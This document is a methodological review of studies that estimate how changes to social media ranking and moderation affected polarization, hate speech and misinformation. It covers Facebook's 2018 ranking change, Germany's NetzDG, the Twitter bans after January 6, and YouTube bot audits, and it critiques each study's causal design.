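Unlike these three studies, *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) measured people's attitudes, using Italian opinion polls from June 2017 to June 2018. Its theory is that people with extreme views share more posts than moderates, so a ranking system that gives more weight to shares will show everyone more extreme content.

The polls included no questions about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. Facebook reached almost 80% of Italian internet users at the time. The comparison is a difference-in-differences, so it does not rely on a forecast.

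Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the range from centre-left to centre-right. After it, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who used the internet for political opinions. Moving from "centre-left" to "left" counts as extremism by this measure, though many people would consider it a small step.

Affective polarization, measured from how likely respondents were to vote for each party, rose by 0.067 more in the internet group. The text gives this as about 0.9 standard deviations, but the published standard deviation is 0.57, which makes the effect about 0.12 standard deviations (0.067 ÷ 0.57). That is roughly four times the effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.22, so the result is also compatible with the small effects found in experiments.

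Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the ranking change. The estimates were larger when Germano and colleagues left out January to March, so the campaign probably doesn't explain them. But the remaining months followed an election in which anti-establishment parties with a strong online presence made large gains. Even if Facebook hadn't changed its ranking, these parties' supporters may have become more committed, or internet users may have responded more strongly to the result.

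Germano and colleagues also used US surveys from 2016 to 2019 that recorded which platforms people used, which allowed a better comparison between Facebook users and users of other social media. They report a rise in ideological extremism in these surveys too, but the surveys lacked the questions needed to measure affective polarization.

### Twitter's prompt before sharing

Changes to an interface are often easier to date than changes to ranking, because users can see them. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button so that users who pressed it saw a prompt to add their own comment. The company hoped the prompt would make users think before they spread misinformation.

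In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets around that date. In a column about the study, they report that retweets fell by over 15% on average, by about 20% for liberal outlets and by 5% for conservative ones. Outlets with poor factual ratings lost no more than others. At these rates, a liberal and a conservative outlet that each received 100 retweets before would receive 80 and 95 afterwards, raising the conservative outlet's share of the total from 50% to 54%.

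An approaching election should increase news sharing, so it is unlikely to explain the overall fall. It could more easily explain the difference between liberal and conservative outlets, because that week's news might have interested one side more. Facebook also changed its ranking around the election, as Ershov and Morales describe in an earlier version of their study, and this could have affected how people used Twitter.

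To test the political explanation, Ershov and Morales looked at tweets by college football teams. Retweets fell less for teams from mainly Republican counties than for teams from Democratic ones. Election news can hardly explain this difference, so conservative users probably paid less attention to the prompt. Data on individual users who shared news showed the same pattern.

Ershov and Morales suggest that the uneven effect may deepen political divisions. They measured retweets and visits to news sites, both of which fell, but they did not measure attitudes. A liberal who sees fewer liberal articles could even become less hostile to Republicans.

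### The July 2024 break on X

Researchers sometimes infer from a break in the data that a company changed something. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined engagement with posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, and by prominent political accounts. They found a sudden rise around 13 July 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. After that date, Musk's posts received 138% more views, 238% more retweets and 186% more likes, according to Graham.

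The same day, a gunman shot at Trump during a rally, as Gizmodo notes in *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date When Elon's X Started Boosting the Right*. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Joe Biden left the race on 21 July. These events would have sharply increased interest in politics even without a change to the algorithm. The abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, reports that engagement shifted for all the accounts examined, as we would expect whether the cause was the algorithm or the news. The political comparison also covered only five prominent accounts from each side, according to Hindsight Is 365, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles.

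Comparing the three increases gives a rough test of whether X changed how widely it showed Musk's posts. Retweets per view rose by about 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38) and likes per view by about 20%, so people who saw the posts were more likely to share them. If X had simply shown the posts to more people, retweets should have risen about as much as views, or less if the extra viewers were less interested. The pattern fits a surge of interest, but it doesn't rule out a change by the company. An unchanged algorithm that rewards engagement would also have shown such popular posts to more people.

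A better test would compare Musk's posts about rockets or cars with similar posts by other people, since the shooting should have affected posts on those topics less. Repeating the analysis with false dates would not help, because there was no assassination attempt in an ordinary week.

X's published code can't settle the question either. The company released parts of it in 2023 and 2025, but none in July 2024. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found 13 points where the 2025 code depends on models, lists or settings that the company left out. For example, the code by default multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can use another value on the live platform without changing the published code.

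### X's ranking changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 release was a single update that added 65,319 lines, including parts that use Grok, X's language model, for moderation and ranking. A before-and-after study could at best estimate the combined effect of everything that reached users at that time.

More changes followed within months. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites reports that X was moving to ranking by Grok in October 2025, and that in November X began ranking the "Following" feed, which had been a natural source of comparison. On 13 July 2026, Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced that X would show people's posts more often to followers they follow back (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In August, X published ranking weights that gave a predicted reply 5.0 instead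 of 13.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

The reply weight matters because people often reply to posts that anger them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users and found that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' own values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to influence the feed disproportionately, especially for Democrats, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier responded that X had changed this in July by giving far more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that posts designed to provoke anger had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, and the study cannot test these claims because its feeds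 date from September and October 2024.

Researchers do not appear to have published a before-and-after study of the 2026 changes yet. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* applies the new weights in a simulation. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted posts in a single feed. Posts from accounts Mowshowitz followed made up 37% of the first 300 items after the July change, up from 27%. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance if the items are independent, but a person's feed also depends on their recent likes and the day's news.

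To do better, researchers would need a panel of users whose feeds they had been recording since well before July, and repeated survey questions asking those users about the other party. They would also have to account for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 16 weeks after the July change. Hostile posts normally increase during a campaign, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make a helpful change look useless or harmful.

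## Estimating the effect of a change in moderation

Changes in moderation often affect some people more than others, which gives researchers better comparisons than most changes in ranking do. Researchers can compare a country where a law applies with one where it doesn't, followers of a removed account with users who never saw its posts, or comments that scored just above an automatic system's threshold for deletion with comments that scored just below it. But most of the studies measured hostile speech or misinformation, and none measured affective polarization.

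### Germany's law on hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms with more than two million users in the country to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. It became law in October 2017. From January 2018, companies that systematically failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million.

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) used Austria as the comparison because people there also write in German but the law did not apply. The sample was 1,337 Twitter users, made up of people in Germany who followed the far-right party AfD and people elsewhere, mostly in Austria, who followed its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ. The data contain about 160,000 tweets about migration or religion from July 2016 to June 2019. Perspective, a language model from Google, scored each tweet for toxicity from 0 to 100.

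| Average toxicity | Before January 2018 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in Germany | 45.4 | 42.0 | −3.4 |
| Users elsewhere | 40.3 | 42.8 | +2.5 |
| Difference | 5.1 | −0.8 | −5.9 |

The simple difference-in-differences estimate is −5.9 points. When Andres and Slivko compared each user with themselves over time and adjusted for the month and the age of the account, the estimate shrank to −2.15 points, or about 0.10 standard deviations. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from changes in who was tweeting. They also found 11% fewer tweets that were very likely to attack someone's identity, or about one fewer per user every three months.

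One weakness of the Austrian comparison is that, after both countries held national elections in autumn 2017, the FPÖ joined the government while the AfD went into opposition. The FPÖ entered government two weeks before the German fines took effect. If being in power changed how its supporters wrote about migration, that change would be mistaken for an effect of the German law. Andres and Slivko adjusted for election days and terrorist attacks, but this does not capture a lasting political change. Two of their checks are more helpful, because a false start date of January 2017 produced no effect and the toxicity of tweets on other topics hardly changed.

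### Deleted posts are missing from the data

Andres and Slivko downloaded the tweets in May 2020, so they could not see anything Twitter had deleted by then. Suppose 20 out of 100 tweets have a toxicity score of 90 and the other 80 have a score of 30, for an average of 42. If Twitter deletes four of the toxic tweets, the average of the remaining 96 is 40. Deletion would lower the average by 2 points, about the size of the published effect, even if nobody wrote anything differently.

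Deletion is part of how the law changes what people can read, but it biases estimates of how the law changes what people write.

Andres and Slivko argue that users mostly censored themselves. They cite a 2020 field experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5% of reported hateful tweets and 2.1% of unreported ones. Deleting 3.5% would lower the average in the example by only about 0.3 points. They also found that the median toxicity of each user's monthly tweets fell about as much as the maximum, whereas deletion should mainly lower the maximum. This second argument is weaker because the typical user wrote only two such tweets a month, and the median of two scores is their average.

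Companies' own removal figures can understate how much they moderate. Platforms had a reason to delete posts under their house rules, which kept those posts out of the official NetzDG counts. In 2019, Germany fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026).

### Attacks on refugees and attitudes towards them

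Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied the same law by comparing people and places within Germany. They first analysed 277,135 tweets containing the German word for refugee. After the law, the toxicity of tweets by users who had previously been the most toxic fell by 0.33 standard deviations relative to other users. For AfD followers, it fell by 0.08 standard deviations relative to non-followers.

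The smaller estimate is more believable. Labelling users by their own earlier tweets can produce regression to the mean, as in the study of Reddit and ChatGPT. An event study cannot detect it here because the researchers used the whole period before the law to label users. With regression to the mean alone, the estimates would stay flat until the law and then drop, as they do in the published graph. The second comparison mostly avoids the problem because following the AfD does not depend on a user's toxicity scores.

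Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied violence by comparing 4,466 municipalities each quarter from 2016 to 2019. They expected the law to matter most where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. Before the law, trends in attacks on refugees were similar in places with many and few followers. Afterwards, attacks fell more in places with many. The researchers report that one standard deviation more followers led to a 1% larger fall.

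That percentage is probably too low. It comes from a coefficient of −0.009 for the inverse hyperbolic sine of the attack count, which behaves like a logarithm for large counts but is also defined at zero. Such a coefficient approximates a percentage change only when counts are large, and the average municipality had about 0.14 attacks a quarter. Going from one attack to none lowers the transformed count by 0.88, so −0.009 corresponds to roughly one fewer attack per 100 municipalities each quarter. Since 100 municipalities normally had about 14 attacks a quarter, the fall is closer to 7%.

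Another concern is that the government passed the law in response to a wave of hatred. Attacks had peaked in early 2016, and a law that follows a peak can seem to work because attacks would have fallen anyway. Jiménez Durán and colleagues point out that a general decline should also have reduced attacks in places where many people voted for the AfD, but attacks there rose relative to other places. The result also held when the researchers left out the first quarter of 2016.

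They then compared Germany with a synthetic control made from 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. The *P*-value of 0.045 is 1 in 22, because Germany had the most extreme result of the 22 countries. Lithuania made up 55% of the synthetic control, though the estimate was similar without it.

The outcome closest to polarization is attitudes towards refugees. About 18,000 people answered questions such as whether refugees were good for the economy, in 2016 and again in 2018. On an index from 0 to 1, people who used social media at least weekly became 0.008 less positive relative to other people, with a standard error of 0.006. An improvement larger than about 0.004 is therefore unlikely. Weekly use is a crude measure of exposure to hateful posts, but if the law reduced violence, it apparently did so without improving social media users' attitudes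 towards refugees.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law made it harder to organise attacks. Its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. But the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Group attacks were also more common in those data, so the effect relative to the number of attacks may have been no larger.

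### Twitter's removals after the Capitol attack

After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed Trump and about 70,000 other accounts within a week. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in a panel of more than 500,000 users matched to voter records. The panel included 1,361 of the removed users, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*.

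The researchers measured how often people shared links to websites known for misinformation, before 6 January and after 12 January. They compared followers of the removed accounts with people who had followed none of them. According to UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024), the followers shared more misinformation than the panel's average before the removals and less than average afterwards. Some people who spread misinformation also left Twitter voluntarily, as Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* notes, so the fall in misinformation was not due only to the accounts Twitter removed.

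McCabe and colleagues also compared sharing just before and just after the removals. This is a regression discontinuity with a date as the cutoff, and it works only if nothing else changed on that date. But the attack had just taken place, and Congress had just confirmed Joe Biden's victory, which made many false claims about the vote count less useful to share. Comparing followers with non-followers does not solve this problem if the attack affected Trump's followers more. McCabe and colleagues say they cannot determine how large the effect of the removals was.

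*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) examined the same event and came closer to measuring ideological polarization. It tracked the political leaning of the news sites that survey respondents shared in 2020 and 2021. The study used an interrupted time series and matched 762 respondents with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news in 2020, because Reddit made no comparable removals.

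They report that liberals and conservatives on Twitter moved apart immediately after the removals, that sharing then drifted back towards the centre, and that Reddit showed neither change. Their estimates do not support such a clear contrast:

| Change after 8 January 2021 | Twitter (standard error) | Reddit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between liberals and conservatives, per step of self-reported ideology | +0.0091 (0.004) | +0.0097 (0.011) |
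| Distance from the political centre | +0.0311 (0.007) | −0.0311 (0.015) |

In the first row, the Reddit estimate is slightly larger than the Twitter one but too imprecise to be significant. The comparison therefore gives no reason to attribute the growing distance between the two sides to the removals. In the second row, the platforms clearly differ. But the equation measures time from the start of 2020, not from the removals, so these coefficients do not give the size of the jump on 8 January. Buntain and Snegovaya say their results should not be interpreted as explicitly causal.

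### Where removed users go

The fall in hostile posts on one platform can be larger than the total fall across all platforms. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 people who each write 10 hostile posts a day. Of these, 400 move to a smaller site with no moderation and each write 15 a day. Each post reached 200 people on the first platform and reaches 50 on the second.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
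| Hostile posts a day on the first platform | 10,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Hostile posts a day on both platforms | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |
| Views a day on both platforms | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | −85% |

A researcher who studied only the first platform would report that the hostile posts had disappeared. The second row shows whether the removed users calmed down, and the third shows what the public sees. None of the three totals shows that the 400 users who moved have become more hostile.

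Users can also move between forums on the same platform. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. Users of the banned forums who stayed on Reddit reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become more hateful. However, more users of the banned forums left Reddit than expected, and the study could not follow them.

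Later studies did look at other sites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, examined two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Activity fell in both, but users from r/The_Donald, the forum for Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization after the move. In January 2021, Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a network popular with the American right. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) found that this did not reduce its users' total activity on fringe sites. Parler's users could easily switch to similar networks, and a study of Parler alone would have found a fall in activity of almost 100%.

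People who lose their accounts may also become more committed to their new platform. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) matched 15 million posts on Gettr, another network popular with the right, with 12 million tweets. People Twitter had banned were more likely to keep using Gettr than people who were active on both platforms, although the two groups posted similar content.

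Another approach is to measure public attention wherever it occurs. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers using Google searches and Wikipedia page views. A difference-in-differences analysis found that attention had fallen by 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia after 12 months. These figures include searches and page views by people who had followed an influencer to another site. But devoted followers don't need to search for someone whose new channel they already know, so the measure reflects the general public's attention better than theirs.

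### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

Facebook gives each comment a score for how likely it is to incite violence. Above one threshold, it hides the comment from anyone who has not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. A regression discontinuity compares comments that score just above and just below the deletion threshold. These comments are probably almost identical, so a difference in what happens next is likely to be due to the deletion.

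The threshold does not decide every case. Facebook deletes some comments below it after users report them, and other systems exempt some comments above it. Researchers then use a fuzzy regression discontinuity, in which the threshold serves as an instrument for deletion:

effect of deletion = jump in the later outcome ÷ jump in the probability of deletion

Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it. Over the next week, commenters just below the threshold average 0.23 rule violations, and those just above it average 0.17. The effect of deletion is −0.06 ÷ 0.50 = −0.12 violations. This complier effect applies to comments that Facebook deleted only because they crossed the threshold.

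Researchers also have to decide how close to the threshold a comment's score must be for the comment to be included. A narrower range makes the comments more alike but leaves less data. Researchers should check that authors on both sides had behaved similarly beforehand, and that comments don't bunch just below the threshold, which would suggest that people had learned to keep their scores under it.

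*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million comments by US adults from June to August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, and outside researchers could not have done the study without the company's scores. The table shows the effects of deletion and, for comparison, the averages just below the threshold.

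| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders' violations, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders' posts and comments, next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the same threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |

First-time offenders broke the rules about half as often, partly because they wrote less. Their violations per 100 posts and comments fell from about 1.8 to 1.3, or by roughly a quarter. After four weeks, these users no longer wrote detectably less, but they still committed fewer violations. In short threads, violations fell almost as much when the researchers excluded the original author, so other people must have changed their behavior too. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads.

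Hiding comments made no detectable difference to later behaviour. This agrees with *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. One possible reason is that users get a warning when their comment is deleted but may never notice when it is hidden.

The Facebook estimates apply only at the thresholds the company used, and they compare deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it fully visible. A "violation" here means a comment that Facebook hid or deleted, so if warned users learned to express the same threat in words the system missed, their violations would fall without any change in their hostility.

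### Twitter in 2022 and Meta in 2025

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon dismissed much of its staff, including many content moderators. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before, and stayed high until at least May 2023. They say they cannot attribute the rise to any particular policy. The rise had started just before the purchase, and Twitter also restored banned accounts and began selling verification badges in the same period.

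Buntain and Snegovaya note that the platform has also since lost many of its liberal users, which could by itself have changed the average post. Following the same accounts over time would help, but the company has closed the research service that academics used to collect tweets.

National laws offer one possible comparison. Twitter could cut its voluntary moderation everywhere, but in Germany NetzDG still required it to act on complaints. If the cuts increased hate speech, it should have risen more in German-language tweets from Switzerland than in those from Germany. Austria would no longer be a good comparison, because it had introduced a similar law in 2021. This design would be weaker if Twitter ignored the German law too, which it might have done. Andres and Slivko mention a lawsuit over its failure to remove illegal posts.

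Meta's changes seem easier to study because one of them applied only in the United States. On 7 January 2025, the company announced that it would replace third-party fact-checkers there with notes written by users, while keeping fact-checkers in other countries. Researchers can therefore compare American users with users elsewhere. This comparison could at best reveal the effect of ending fact-checking, not of the whole announcement, because Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech and began showing more political content, and it did not limit those changes to the United States.

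The timing also weakens the comparison. Meta announced the change two months after Trump won the presidential election and two weeks before his inauguration. If American users' posts became more hostile than British users' posts that winter, the change of president could be the reason. Companies often change their rules because politics has changed, so the two causes often coincide. British users also see American posts, including false ones that no longer carry a label, so the comparison group is partly exposed to the change.

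A third difference could remove some of this influence. Suppose that fact-checkers had often flagged certain pages before 2025 and rarely flagged others:

| Growth in shares after the change | Often flagged | Rarely flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +30% | +20% | 10 points |
| Britain | +12% | +8% | 4 points |

The estimate is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. The inauguration would bias it only if it helped often-flagged pages more than other American pages, which is quite possible if most of the often-flagged pages supported Trump. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used the same structure to study whether NetzDG drove people away from the platforms it covered. They found that those platforms gained about 8% more users in Germany, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites in other countries.

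Any study of looser moderation also needs a measure of hostility that doesn't depend on enforcement. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts a day and a company removes 600 of them. It then relaxes its rules, users write 1,500, and it removes 300. Removals have halved, while the number of hateful posts left on the platform has tripled from 400 to 1,200. To avoid relying on removals, researchers can collect a random sample of posts within minutes of publication, before moderators act, and score them with the same model before and after the change. They can check later which posts are still online, to measure what people wrote separately from what the company removed.

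## Separating what the algorithm does from what users choose

Because feed ranking responds to what users do, a record of someone's feed does not show how much the algorithm contributed to it. To estimate that contribution, researchers have to decide which of the user's choices to treat as given, even though earlier ranking may have influenced those choices.

### The chain from following to clicking

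The process repeats in five steps:

1. A user follows some accounts.
2. Those accounts publish posts, which makes them available to the user.
3. The algorithm ranks the available posts and may add some from other accounts.
4. The user clicks on some of the posts that appear, which gives the algorithm data for the next ranking.
5. The user follows new accounts and drops old ones, partly because of what appeared.

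Suppose that 30% of the posts from the accounts a user follows come from the other party's side. The algorithm ranks these posts slightly lower, so they make up 27% of what the user sees. They make up 24% of what the user clicks on. Over the next year, most of the new accounts the user follows are ones the feed has shown, and the other side's share of posts from followed accounts falls to 20%. With a chronological feed, the user's own tastes would have reduced that share only to 28%.

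| Cross-party share of posts | Start, ranked feed | A year later, ranked feed | A year later, chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available from followed accounts | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Shown in the feed | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| Clicked | 24% | 16% | 25% |

A researcher who arrives after a year and holds the follow list constant compares 20% with 18%, and concludes that ranking removes 2 percentage points. But the user would have seen 28% without ranking, so the full effect is 10 points:

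full effect = (28 − 20) through following + (20 − 18) through selection and order = 8 + 2

The researcher would miss the 8 points and attribute them to the user's choice of accounts.

Controlling for follows can also produce an effect where none exists. Suppose an experiment randomly gives 100 people a ranked feed and 100 a chronological one, and ranking changes nobody's feelings. Each group contains 50 strong partisans with a thermometer gap of 60 points and 50 weak partisans with a gap of 40. Everyone with the ranked feed stops following the other side, but only the strong partisans with the chronological feed do.

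Both groups average 50 points, so comparing everyone in them correctly shows no effect. But if the researcher compares only people who no longer follow the other side, the average is 50 with the ranked feed and 60 with the chronological one. Ranking then seems to reduce polarization by 10 points. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the researcher selects people by something that happened after the assignment.

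Researchers have tried four main ways to separate ranking from choice, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Held fixed | Allowed to respond | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-by-stage comparison | Users' friends and what they share | Which posts appear and which ones users click | Where do cross-party posts drop out? |
| A group kept off the algorithm | Which feed each person has | Follows, clicks and ranking, for as long as the group exists | How does having a ranked feed change what people see, by any route? |
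| Programmed accounts | The viewing history up to a certain point | Later recommendations | Would following the recommendations lead to more partisan videos than the real user watched? |
| Both feeds for the same user | The user, the moment and the follow list | Only the selection and order of posts | What does ranking change today, given the accounts followed? |

### Stage-by-stage comparison on Facebook

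*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the best-known attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, used six months of records on 10.1 million US users who gave a political ideology in their profiles. They called a news story cross-cutting if the people who shared it leaned towards the side opposite the user's.

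| Share of news stories that were cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The first two rows are the published figures, and the last two are rough estimates from the published ratios. A cross-cutting story was 8% less likely than an agreeable one to appear in a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely to appear in a conservative's. Among stories that did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

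Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. This was true for conservatives, but for liberals ranking limited exposure slightly more than clicking did. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan called the paper the "not our fault" study, according to Fortune (2015). Critics quoted in the same article objected that ranking and choice are linked and have cumulative effects.

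The article itself supports this objection, since it explains that Facebook's ranking depended partly on how often a user had clicked on links to certain websites. A liberal who ignores links to Fox News in July may therefore see fewer of them in August. The study would count ignoring the links as the user's choice and seeing fewer of them as the algorithm's effect, although the choice led to the effect.

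The ranking figures also reflect some of the user's behaviour. Of the 3.8 billion potential exposures to friends' stories, 903 million reached a screen, and that number depended on how often people logged in and how far they scrolled, as well as on the algorithm. The click figures leave out some of the algorithm's influence, because Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for the fact that people click less on posts lower in the feed. If the algorithm placed cross-cutting stories lower, the clicks they lost as a result are counted in neither set of figures.

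By far the largest drop for liberals, from 45% to 24%, came from having like-minded friends. The study treats friendships as given, which is more reasonable for Facebook, where most people know their friends from school, work or family, than for Twitter or X, where users often follow strangers they found through the platform.

A follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), explained why the study had relied on profiles, even though only a quarter of active US adults had listed an ideology on theirs. Inferring ideology from people's behaviour would have covered more users. But friends' posts and Facebook use can affect that behaviour, so selecting people by it could introduce the kind of bias in the example of the two groups of 100. The follow-up also left open whether Facebook showed people fewer cross-cutting stories because they were cross-cutting or for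 some other reason.

### Twitter's long-running control group

Using a randomized group kept off the algorithm avoids having to choose what to hold constant. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compares a random 1% of accounts, which Twitter kept on the chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016, with a random 4% that had the ranked feed. The 1% group also includes accounts created later, which Twitter assigned to it when they were opened.

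Their measure, amplification, is the percentage by which ranking increases a group's audience. If 10% of people with the chronological feed and 15% of people with the ranked feed see at least one tweet from a party's politicians, that party's amplification is 50%.

From April to August 2020, the ranking algorithm amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. The difference was largest in Canada, where it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, which is evidence against the idea that it favoured extreme parties.

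Huszár and colleagues found no significant relationship between party and amplification for individual politicians. Amplification can still differ between whole parties, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 10% of users, and ranking doubles each one's audience. Their party then reaches 20% of users if both gain the same new readers, and 30% if they gain entirely different ones.

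By 2020, many users had spent four years with one feed or the other, long enough for their follow lists to diverge. The comparison between the two feeds includes any effect of those differences. In the cross-party posts example, it would give the full 10 points, while a comparison that held the follow list constant would give only 2. The comparison between feeds does not show how much of the total came from differences in whom users followed.

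Algorithms still influenced what the control group saw. Twitter suggested accounts for these users to follow and personalized their search results and notifications. If the suggestions pushed both groups towards the same accounts, the comparison does not measure that influence. People with the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found through ranking and then shared. The researchers expect this interference to make their estimates too low.

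Huszár and colleagues measured whose posts reached people but did not study attitudes. A party's larger audience could include opponents who dislike it more after reading its tweets, so researchers can't infer an effect on polarization from amplification alone.

### Programmed accounts on YouTube

Outside researchers have no such control group, and the records they can collect can easily lead them to overestimate the algorithm's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, someone who clicks on a recommended far-right video may have been looking for one.

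Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices with programmed accounts, or bots. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot.

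One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's history and followed a rule. They chose either the top recommendation beside the video, a random one from the same sidebar, or a random video from the homepage. The researchers defined preference as the difference in the partisanship of what the bots watched:

preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

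When the real person was a heavy viewer of far-right channels, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were considerably more moderate than that person's. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence.

They support this with a regression that has a positive constant. But unless they centred the variables first, that constant describes someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first half. The graphs comparing each type of viewer are better evidence.

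The design tests whether someone who followed recommendations blindly would watch more partisan videos than the real person did. But the real person also saw recommendations and chose among them. Suppose that partisan videos would make up 40% of someone's viewing if YouTube offered only a search box. With recommendations, 30% of the suggested videos are partisan, but the person favors those, so partisan videos make up 50% of their viewing. A bot that chooses suggested videos at random gets 30%. The formula attributes 50 − 30 = 20 points to the person's preference and makes the algorithm look moderating, even though the recommendations raised the person's partisan viewing by 10 points.

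To estimate that increase, researchers would need to know what the same person would watch without recommendations. They can't learn this from bots, which have no tastes of their own.

Bots are better suited to measuring how the algorithm responds when a user's viewing habits change. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing history of a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's. If the bots, which compressed months of viewing into a few days, are a good guide to real use, someone who loses interest in far-right videos can change most of their recommendations fairly quickly.

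### Comparing two feeds for the same user

Another way to isolate ranking is to collect a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

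Posts in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Political posts there expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Users also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

That last figure is not comparable to the effects of about 0.03 standard deviations in the randomized experiments, though it looks much larger. Users reported how a single post had just made them feel, and the researchers divided the effect by the spread of those answers instead of the spread of thermometer ratings. A reaction to one post may also fade within minutes.

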